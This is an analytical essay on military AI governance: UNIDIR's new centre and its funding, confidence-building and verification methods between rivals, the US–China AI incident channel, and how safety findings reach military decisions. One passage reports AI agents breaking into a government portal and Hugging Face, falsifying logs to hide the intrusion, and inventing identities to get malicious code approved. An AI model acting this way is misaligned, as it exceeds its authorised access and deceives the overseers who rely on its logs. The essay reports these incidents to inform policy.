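On 17 June 2026, the last day of the exchanges in Geneva, UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as a permanent home for work it was already doing. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Robin Geiss and Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads its security and technology programme, say that people working on arms control, human rights and civilian AI often discuss the same problems without meeting. Geiss and Persi Paoli want to bring what civilian AI has learned about testing and risk management into security policy, and to study newer subjects such as AI agents.

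In October the centre opened a forum for governments, companies, academics and campaigners. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the UN system. The forum accompanies three projects.

The project on industry conduct is the furthest along. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched it at the REAIM summit in February and are drafting voluntary guidelines for companies on design, data, testing and maintenance. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* says that companies can help write the guidelines without endorsing them or committing to anything. The guidelines would have more force if defence ministries put them into contracts, because a supplier that ignored a rule on testing would then risk losing the sale.

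Another project is a lexicon. According to Berliner Zeitung, Geiss told reporters that states often mean different things by words such as "autonomy" and "safety", which makes negotiations harder. A shared lexicon would help when delegations misunderstand each other, but less when they understand each other and disagree. For example, the dispute over whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" its target is fundamentally about which weapons an agreement would cover.

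The last project, with the UN's training and research institute UNITAR, concerns the misuse of AI by armed groups. Geiss said that such groups already use AI to plan and carry out operations and to organise supplies. These uses go beyond the best-documented cases, which mostly involve propaganda and remotely piloted drones. Governments now rely largely on anecdotes and companies' own reports to judge how armed groups use AI. The project could settle the question if UNIDIR publishes dated examples with evidence of what the AI contributed.

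### Do all five nuclear powers fund the centre?

News reports disagree about who pays for this work. Boston 25 News, carrying an Associated Press story, reported Geiss as saying that the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Berliner Zeitung reported that all five fund the institute. UNIDIR's *Funding and support* supports the second version, because it lists all five among the institute's donors in 2025, before the centre existed. The accounts in the director's report also cover the institute as a whole:

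| Donor | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | $388,085 | $191,436 |
| France | $201,266 | None yet |
| United States | $149,589 | $100,000 |
| Russia | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 | None yet |
| Microsoft, for comparison | $250,000 | $30,000 |

The five governments together supplied less than 8% of UNIDIR's voluntary contributions in 2025. UNIDIR also refunded $299,830 to the United States that year, twice what the United States gave.

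The centre's staff come mainly from the security and technology programme. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, February 2026) lists that programme's supporters in its acknowledgements as Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft. France is the only one of the five on that list. General contributions to the institute may help to pay for the centre indirectly, but UNIDIR's pages do not show that all five fund it directly.

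### Paying for research on yourself

An institute that depends on governments and companies for funding may avoid annoying them. In 2025, UNIDIR's donors tied 44% of their money closely to particular purposes and another 49% to a broader programme, which left 7% for UNIDIR to spend freely. According to the United Nations, about 85% of UNIDIR's income in 2014 was for specific projects. UNIDIR appears to have somewhat more freedom now, though the categories may not match exactly.

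This kind of funding is more likely to influence the choice of subject than the findings. A government can fund a study of responsible use and choose not to fund a study of its own air strikes. South Korea and Spain, which had both hosted REAIM summits, funded Afina's study of the REAIM regional consultations. The study was useful to many other countries, but it needed a funder that wanted it done.

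UNIDIR's best defence against donor influence is that its donors disagree with one another. The European Union and Germany each gave about $2 million in 2025, together roughly 35% of voluntary contributions, and the rest came from donors as politically different as Russia and Norway. No single government could easily dictate a conclusion without the others noticing. But shrinking budgets weaken this defence. On cautious assumptions, UNIDIR expects to spend $4.2 million more than it receives in 2027, and a deficit like that will make it harder to refuse a large donor.

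Microsoft's role is more awkward because it is helping to develop the guidelines on industry conduct, which could apply to its own military business. It also gave $250,000 in 2025 and, according to UNIDIR (2026), supported the launch of UNIDIR's expert roundtable on AI and security. Companies know things about design and testing that UNIDIR cannot learn elsewhere, so excluding them would probably make the guidelines worse. Secrecy is harder to justify, because some contributors have chosen not to appear on the public list and readers cannot tell whether a company helped to write a rule that suits it. UNIDIR could solve most of this problem by publishing every contributor's name and comments.

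### Can an institute without a laboratory judge AI?

The centre's web page lists eight team members, mostly researchers in policy and security. UNIDIR does not claim to run a laboratory that could measure how often a targeting program misidentifies a bus as a tank. When a company says at a UNIDIR conference that its system is reliable, the organisers usually have to judge the claim from the company's own account, a rival's objections or public evidence.

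UNIDIR could reasonably say that it doesn't need to do its own measuring for training and general advice. An institute can arrange for testers to explain to diplomats, who have to decide what to require of a weapon, what a test can show. But to make claims about particular systems or about what armed groups can do, UNIDIR would need its own engineers or an arrangement with a laboratory that takes no money from suppliers.

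### Study in place of limits

Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, complained in November that states had agreed only to talk about autonomous weapons "for the 14th year". On this view, research gives governments a respectable reason to wait, because each study raises further questions while armies buy the weapons.

The voting record suggests that lack of research is not the main obstacle. In December 2025, 164 states voted for the Geneva talks to finish their draft with a view to negotiations, and six voted against. Most of the six had enough information about autonomous weapons, and some were developing them, so more studies would probably not have changed their votes.

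The seismic experts also worked for almost 18 years before full negotiations began, and few people now think they wasted their time. They ended each stage with something reusable, such as a data format or a tested network, whereas a conference that ends with an exchange of views may not. Disarmament institutes can best answer Tegmark's complaint by producing things negotiators could use on the first day of serious talks, including draft definitions and procedures that officials from rival states have already tried.

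### The American objection to the UN

The American view that military "superintelligence" does not belong on the UN's agenda has a practical case behind it. A few countries and companies build the most advanced systems, and they will not discuss those systems' weaknesses in front of 193 delegations. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could reduce the danger more than a UN resolution that both ignore. The United States has also worked with other countries outside the UN, leading a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023.

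Countries that build no advanced AI can still buy it, be attacked with it, or have a war start next door because of it. Pakistan reminded the disarmament committee in October that armies already use AI to identify targets on the battlefield. Most such countries will have no seat in talks between two great powers, and the UN is one of the few places where they can question both. A small group could negotiate the technical details while the UN deals with subjects that affect everyone, such as the duties of companies that export military AI.

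The United States voted against the resolution on military AI in December 2025 but still gave UNIDIR another $100,000 by the end of the following March. Russia did the same.

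## Confidence-building and verification between rivals

Governments that vote against each other at the UN can still agree to warn each other about accidents. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as reporting an incident, that lowers mistrust between states. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish such measures from arms control because they rely on openness and cooperation and don't require states to change their weapons. Verification means checking whether a state keeps a commitment. It requires a commitment precise enough for a violation to be identifiable, and evidence that the state being checked cannot easily fake.

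Suppose country A announces that it will test a swarm of sea drones on Tuesday, 50 km off its coast. The announcement is a confidence-building measure. If country B's satellite finds the swarm in the right place on Tuesday, B has verified the announcement. After twenty years of accurate announcements, B may stop checking, and at that point it trusts A. Rivals seldom reach that point, but announcements and satellite checks are useful to them even without trust.

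### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the American aircraft carrier Essex. Crews on both sides cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, and a nervous officer could have started a battle that neither government wanted.

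The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Ships had to keep clear of the other side's formations, and crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. Captains used agreed signals to announce what they were about to do. Each side broadcast a warning, normally three to five days ahead, before exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met regularly to review them.

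Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, an American captain could see for himself whether a Soviet cruiser was pointing its guns at him, and he could photograph it. The agreement did not require inspectors or limit the number of ships. In October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war without fighting. American officials reported fewer serious incidents after 1972, but relations between the two countries had also improved, so the agreement may not account for all of the decline. In 1988, Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over passage through coastal waters that the agreement had never settled.

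A similar agreement could work for drones, since a crew doesn't need to know anything about a drone's software to see that it is diving at their ship. The agreement would do little about a program used inside a headquarters to recommend targets, because rivals can't observe it.

### Five candidate measures

Incident notification is the simplest measure. If jamming sends a surveillance drone across a border, its owner tells the neighbour at once, which makes the neighbour less likely to treat the flight as a probe. The notice exposes a weakness by showing that jamming can defeat the drone's navigation. The owner can reveal less by reporting only what the neighbour needs ("unarmed, out of our control since 14:10, heading north-east") and leaving out the cause.

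A state can also declare that it will not use AI for certain tasks, such as launching nuclear weapons or attacking early-warning satellites. A rival that believes the declaration can stop planning for the worst case. Such a promise reveals almost no technical information, so it is easy to make but also to break in secret. Rivals may still learn something from the tasks a state leaves off its list, because they will ask why it omitted them.

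Agreeing on shared test methods would be more ambitious. Two armies could agree how many independent trials a claim of reliability needs, which weather the trials must cover and what counts as a failure. This could keep badly tested weapons away from a tense border, where one of them might mistake an airliner for a bomber. Sharing statistical methods would reveal little, but sharing results would show an enemy where to attack, and even a list of test scenarios would show which tricks an army fears. States have started by cooperating with friendly countries. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) reports that over 50 states have endorsed the American-led political declaration of 2023, which calls for rigorous testing across a system's life and has a working group on assurance. Russia and China have not endorsed it.

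Autonomous vehicles could carry agreed signals, perhaps a light or a radio code meaning "no crew on board, steering itself". A frigate captain would then know that a radio warning is useless and that the boat's odd turn is probably not a message from its government. In 2021 the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. However, a signal makes a drone easier to find and lets an enemy identify which vessels it can sink without killing anyone. Militaries would switch the signals off in wartime and might fake them before a surprise attack, so the signals are mainly useful in peacetime and early in a crisis.

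States could also limit where autonomous systems operate, for instance by keeping them 20 km from a disputed border. Rival systems would meet less often, and each state could check the other's compliance by radar. Such a limit reveals nothing about the software, but a forbidden zone drawn tightly around a submarine's patrol area would reveal its location. Larger zones, including some around empty water, would partly solve this.

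Signals and geographical limits seem the best place for rivals to begin, because both concern behaviour the other side can observe. Neither covers decision-support software. The REAIM (2024) blueprint encourages confidence-building measures and the exchange of lessons learned, but it does not choose among measures or set out a procedure for any.

### When an accident looks like an attack

Events in 2026 made incident notification more urgent. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to the IBTimes story *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted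 real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

Australia is an American ally and could simply call Washington. If the same agent had entered a Chinese health database, officials in Beijing would have seen an intruder working from an American company's servers and covering its tracks, as a state's hackers do. They might not have believed that OpenAI was acting alone, since it has an agreement with the Pentagon. A break-in at a rival's AI laboratory would be more dangerous still. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, and a government that expects such sabotage is likely to mistake an accidental break-in for it.

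How much a notice helps depends on how often the sender lies. Suppose that of 1,000 intrusions from a rival's territory, 950 are deliberate and 50 are accidents, and that the rival reports 40 of the accidents.

| False "accident" notices after deliberate intrusions | Notices received | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 50 | About 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 135 | 30% |

Without a notice, the victim should put the chance of an accident at about 5%. A notice from even a fairly dishonest rival raises this to 30%, which might justify a phone call before a counterattack. But the notice would not calm a government whose hospitals had just lost power. The sender would need to back it with something the victim can check, such as the agent's instructions or a record of when the company shut the agent down. Sending the notice before the victim finds the intruder would also help.

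### The US–China channel

In late September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House used President Trump's preferred term, referring to "SI incidents" and the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" in both places. China's commerce ministry said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

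The agreement leaves most practical questions open. The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it, as the Greek publication InfoCom noted. On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, but he did not make clear whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did.

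Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first needs rules that make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, Washington might learn from Beijing that an American AI agent was in a Chinese network. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other and find technical staff. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent entering websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold might generate so many alerts that officials stop reading them. Under Chan's, a quiet intrusion into a military network might go unreported because it had not yet caused any damage.

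A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that a threshold for notification can be short and clear. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement could start with a similarly narrow list, perhaps incidents affecting hospitals, power grids, and nuclear command and warning systems. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

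The leaders went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least in Bessent's account. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a much narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover even a program that schedules fuel deliveries, while the second might allow an autonomous drone to attack a patrol boat if both sides regarded the attack as minor.

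VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the commitment would work. For now, the two sides have declared a use of AI off-limits without making clear what that use covers, so a rival could not verify compliance even with full access, because it would not know what to look for.

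Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither country wants to reveal much. But a list of incidents, two telephone numbers and a monthly test call would reveal very little, so competition would not easily explain a failure to agree on them.

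### Why a missile is easier to inspect than a program

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the readings differed. The inspectors did not have to open the missile or learn how its warheads worked.

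Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can sometimes work out what parts of a neural network do by examining its weights, but these methods are not yet mature enough for experts to accept the results as conclusive, and two rival delegations would be even harder to convince.

Software is also easy to copy. A state that deletes a targeting program in front of inspectors may still have a copy on a memory stick, whereas cutting up a missile leaves it with one missile fewer.

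A software update can also make an inspection's findings out of date. Suppose an army promises that its 400 drones will never attack without approval, but has secretly altered 20 of them. An inspector who examines 30 drones chosen at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one altered drone. The inspection would remain useful for months if altering a drone meant rebuilding it in a factory. But if the army can update its whole fleet by radio, it can show the inspector 400 unaltered drones at noon and alter them all by evening.

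Inspecting a military AI system can also make it easier to defeat, which isn't true of counting missiles. An inspector who can run a tank recogniser on a few thousand pictures can find out which paint patterns confuse it, and his army can then paint its tanks that way. Access to the model's weights could make the search for such patterns much faster. An army therefore has a good reason to refuse inspection even if it is keeping its promises.

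### Technical proposals for verification

Some researchers want to monitor computing hardware. Training one of the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide because of its power supply and purchases. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that such chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would later give a record of the training to inspectors, who would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training. If the repeated parts led from one snapshot to the next, the record would probably be genuine. Shavit and two colleagues have since tested ways of checking such records on small language models, but no agreement between states uses the full scheme.

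Chip monitoring applies to large training runs rather than fielded weapons. Engineers can train a tank recogniser on a single computer and run it on a board small enough for a drone. Monitoring could show that a country had trained a very large model, but not whether an army then used the model to write reports or choose targets.

A different set of proposals would let an inspector test a model without seeing it. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The army would load its encrypted model into this area, the inspector would load encrypted test questions, and only the score would come out, with a signature from the processor confirming which program had run. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. Later that year, other researchers published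 an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from such processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an army under inspection would have unless both sides guarded the room.

Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative that does not depend on sealed hardware. They let a computer prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. A 2024 system called zkLLM could do this for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes per proof. At 15 minutes each, the 3,000 trials needed to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 would take about a month on one machine, which is slow but conceivable for an inspection. Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor sealed hardware can show that the drone runs the model the inspector tested.

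Logs that reveal tampering come closest to what fielded weapons need. A program calculates a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

H is a public function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result. If someone later changes the entry "14:03, officer approved the target", its fingerprint changes, and so does every later fingerprint. The army could still recalculate the whole chain, so it would send its rival the latest fingerprint every evening. The rival would learn nothing about the entries, but after an incident the army could disclose the relevant hour and the rival could check that nobody had rewritten it. Browser makers have relied on similar logs for years to catch fraudulent website certificates, so the mathematics is well tested.

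The log cannot show that an entry was true when the army made it, or that the army recorded everything. It also has to be kept where the machine cannot tamper with it, since agents falsified logs at Hugging Face. Its best use may be to support an honest accident notice. A state that had sent fingerprints of its log every evening for a year could show that it had not invented its account of the accident afterwards.

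### "A human authorises any nuclear use"

Suppose two nuclear powers sign a commitment that a human will authorise any use of nuclear weapons, and let inspectors in to check it.

| To confirm that | An inspector could | But could not |
|---|---|---|
| Crews need a human order | Watch a launch drill at a base | Rule out a second, automatic route for the order |
| No software can send the order | Examine the equipment at one command post | Know what an update changes the next day, or what other posts contain |
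| A leader has not delegated the decision | Read published policy and interview officers | See secret instructions |
| The leader really decides | Ask how staff present warnings and options | Measure how far an AI assessment determined the answer |

A rival that examined the equipment would learn how launch orders travel, and therefore how to block or forge them, so no nuclear power is likely to allow it. Even a launch drill shows only how the crew behaves while being watched.

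The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Most accounts hold that a few officers in a bunker would still have had to act before any missiles were launched. If so, Perimeter would have complied with the commitment, although the authorising human might have been a junior officer following a checklist. The American public learned of the system only after the Cold War, which suggests that inspectors might find little evidence of a similar system.

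The REAIM blueprint uses the same broader formula that Britain, France and the United States used at the UN, covering both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the steps that inform it. Verifying compliance would mean looking inside early-warning systems, where an error may do the most damage. Geiss, UNIDIR's director, told reporters that AI is spreading into so many areas, from reconnaissance to early warning, that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026).

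A commitment against automatic launch systems may be worth making even if nobody can verify it. An officer who objects to such a system can cite the commitment, and the government would be embarrassed if a defector or a leaked contract revealed that it had one. But a rival planning for the worst case should not rely on the commitment.

### Should rivals share safety methods?

Suppose army A finds a training method that halves the targeting mistakes of its attack drones. Out of every 1,000 drones that rival B launches, 100 hit the wrong object, such as a bus or a foreign embassy. If A shares the method, only 50 will, and the other 50 will hit what B intended, which may be A's tanks. A would be protecting bystanders but putting more of its own soldiers at risk. Few generals would agree to that, and A's voters might not either.

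Supporters of sharing often point to nuclear safety. American engineers had developed locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1962 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in public, partly hoping the Soviet Union would copy it. This would have served America's interest because a Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer could have killed Americans and started a war. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States also paid for safer storage and transport of Russian warheads.

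The comparison holds for only some AI methods. A lock stops a launch that nobody authorised but doesn't make an authorised missile more accurate. The same is largely true of a device that makes a drone turn back when it loses its radio link, or of a log that shows tampering. A better tank recogniser, by contrast, makes authorised attacks more effective. Even locks have some military value, since a government can spread its weapons over more bases if it worries less about theft.

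Armies could share definitions, statistical methods for testing, and methods that mainly prevent unauthorised or accidental action. They would keep their test images, known weaknesses and error rates secret. Methods for making image recognition robust fall between these two groups, but civilian researchers have already published many of them, so keeping those secret from a rival would achieve little.

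The recipient may refuse the help. In 2007 The New York Times reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but had not handed over its most advanced locks. Pakistani officials feared that American equipment might contain a hidden switch. An army offered a rival's testing software would reasonably have the same worry, because the software would detect the model's weaknesses. Sharing a written method is safer for both, because the recipient can write its own program.

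The subjects Bessent has mentioned for the US–China dialogue mostly avoid the dilemma. He expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that other possible topics include agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to armed groups. Neither government gains when the other loses control of an agent or when a terrorist group obtains a pathogen. But a test of whether a model can help write a cyberweapon also shows its owner how good a cyberweapon it has, so the two sides will probably share their tests more readily than the results.

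## How safety research could change military decisions

An army that discovers a fault in its AI will often repair it and carry on as planned. The more ambitious claim for safety research is that findings about failure change what armies want. They might buy less AI, confine it to narrower roles (finding vehicles in open desert but not in towns), or refuse to field a system until somebody has proved that it works. Evidence of these changes would include cancelled contracts, written limits on where crews may switch a system on, and deliveries rejected for lack of proof.

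The claim covers only findings about how AI fails. Findings about how powerful it is can have the opposite effect, because a paper showing that a model plans cyberattacks well may alarm civilian readers but make military readers want to use the model. Khlaaf and West accuse AI safety advocates of speeding up military adoption by talking about an arms race and threats to human existence.

### From a finding to a changed decision

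In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that looked for missiles in images. When the viewing angle changed, the program was right about 25% of the time but rated its own confidence at about 90%. Such a finding has to survive several more steps before it changes what a crew does:

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Testers discover the fault | Nobody tests that angle, or the result stays secret |
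| Belief | People with authority accept the result | They trust the supplier, or assume the next version has fixed it |
| Requirement | Someone writes a limit or a pass mark into a rule or contract | The wording is vague, or an official waives it |
| Purchase | Buyers reject or alter systems that miss the mark | The army needs something now and no other product does better |
| Use | Crews respect the limit | Under fire, they switch the system on anyway |

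If a finding has a 70% chance of making each of the four transitions between the laboratory and the crew, it has a 24% chance of reaching the crew. The 70% figure is illustrative, and some findings skip steps. For example, a crew that sees its drone attack the wrong truck may stop using it that afternoon, without waiting for a requirement.

### Locks and warheads

Safety research has changed how the United States controls its nuclear weapons, though slowly. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, warned that an accident or a single disturbed person might set off a weapon, and proposed safeguards that included coded locks. Little happened until late 1960, when members of Congress touring NATO bases found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs, in one case guarded by a lone American sentry. American law required the United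 States to keep custody of those bombs, so the problem was legal and political as well as technical. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, were already developing a lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe.

The spread of the locks then depended on their military usefulness. The Navy kept them off its submarine missiles for decades, arguing that a submarine cut off from Washington must still be able to fire. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the finding had put locks on the missiles, but the Air Force was not using them as intended.

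Warhead safety took longer, even though the requirement was unusually clear. In 1968 the government demanded that a new warhead have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over its life in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident such as a fire. Older warheads did not meet this standard, and in November 1974 Sandia urged the government to refit them or restrict their use on aircraft. But refitting competed for money with new weapons, and bombers stayed on alert with the SRAM, one of the missiles whose safety was in doubt. In 1980 a B-52 carrying SRAMs caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles.

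The Pentagon took the SRAM off alert bombers in June 1990, after the heads of the weapons laboratories had pressed for it and The Washington Post had reported the danger. That December, a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown some warheads to be riskier than engineers had believed. Technical evidence had shown by 1974 which weapons were dangerous and what the remedy was. The most urgent step took more than fifteen years, largely because of cost and the Cold War.

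### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence, even though trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread infectious agents across very large areas. Many advisers doubted that a commander could make much use of the weapons, because germs take days to make anyone ill, wind and sunlight change their effect, and an epidemic might reach the attacker's own side. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that cheap and potent weapons would mainly help poorer countries, and that the United States therefore had good reason not to show that they worked.

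Nixon also had political reasons to renounce biological weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a nerve-gas test, and critics abroad were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to retaliate with biological weapons, but Nixon could already threaten a nuclear response, so renouncing them was a popular gesture that gave up little military capability.

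The decision on chemical weapons helps separate these influences, because the same government review covered both kinds of weapon and the sheep had died from a chemical agent. Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept the stockpile for retaliation. Nerve gas acts within minutes, and the armed forces had plans for it. The public was disgusted by both, so military usefulness probably explains much of the difference between the two decisions.

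Technical evidence therefore mattered in 1969 mainly because it concerned usefulness and because a substitute was available. Some military uses of AI are in a similar position. Governments lose little by ruling out automatic nuclear launch, because leaders can already order a launch themselves. Terminal guidance for drones is much harder to give up, because a pilot whose radio link fails has nothing comparable to fall back on.

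The evidence that persuaded the United States apparently did not persuade the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

### What officers trust

The best survey evidence on the belief step comes from senior American officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The services draw many future generals and admirals from these colleges. Each officer read nine short scenarios in which US Army forces adopted a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in the technology after each one. The scenarios varied nine features randomly and independently, including precision, autonomy, civilian casualties and oversight, so the study can estimate the effect of each feature on trust.

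On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the average ratings included these:

| Feature in the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision (the lowest level offered) | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Highest level of civilian casualties | 0.47 |

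The highest level of civilian casualties reduced the officers' trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest level (0–2), the largest effect reported. Their trust did not detectably change when China or Russia also had the technology.

The sample was small. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 responses and more than 800 ratings, and says the sample does not represent the US military. The scenarios asked about a technology that military forces use in a war and did not mention a program that advises leaders, yet Lushenko also presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. The scenarios also told officers how many civilians the system would harm, a number that a real buyer would have to estimate.

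One officer's comment shows how a sensible belief can become a flawed requirement. The officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems without an accountable human. This standard is demanding if it means that 95% of the system's alarms must be right. But if it means that the system must label 95% of objects correctly, the detector from the earlier example would almost pass, even though only 28% of its alarms were right when few objects were targets.

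Officers' trust in an AI system does not determine whether they approve it. The headline of Lushenko's (2023) commentary, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that they can approve systems they do not trust. An officer may have orders to adopt a system or expect the enemy to adopt a similar one.

Younger soldiers seem willing to use AI while doubting it. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets knew more about AI than a comparison group from the public, and were both more excited about it and more worried about its dangers. Among the public, the share who thought AI was more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among the cadets, it was 7 points smaller. These results are more consistent with soldiers limiting how they use AI and asking for proof that it works than with soldiers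 refusing to use it. But the two surveys were three years apart, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

### When tests stop a purchase

Test results have stopped or changed large military purchases. The Sergeant York was an American anti-aircraft gun that used radar and a computer to aim. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion, because tests had shown too little improvement over existing weapons. Soldiers who tried the Army's augmented-reality goggles in 2022 reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress then refused most of the money to buy more and paid for a redesign.

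In both cases, tests showed that the product did not help its users, which is the kind of failure an army most wants to know about. A system that served its crew well but endangered civilians or alarmed a rival might have passed. Neither product depended on machine learning, and public cases of test results stopping an army from buying a machine-learning system are hard to find. Unpublicized cases may exist, since armies rarely announce that a secret prototype has failed.

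Independent testers matter because programme managers want their programmes to survive. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983, after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam and early test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office's director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

The Pentagon's current policy makes several of the steps harder. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy did not define "alignment". The passage is about deploying AI, so the word most naturally has the meaning civilian researchers give it, but it could also refer to agreement among the Department's own offices.

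The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" that leaders must remove, along with obstacles to data sharing and hiring. Hegseth said of such obstacles, "we are blowing up these barriers", in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. On its face, this would cover many of the Pentagon's own safety rules, but not testing required by law. A safety requirement based on research would therefore be harder to waive if Congress wrote it into law than if it appeared only in a departmental manual.

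Suppliers must also be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. Fitting the 3,000 trials needed to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 into that period would mean running 100 a day. A computer can put 3,000 questions to a language model in an afternoon, although writing realistic questions and checking the answers takes much longer. Flying 3,000 varied drone missions in 30 days would be impractical.

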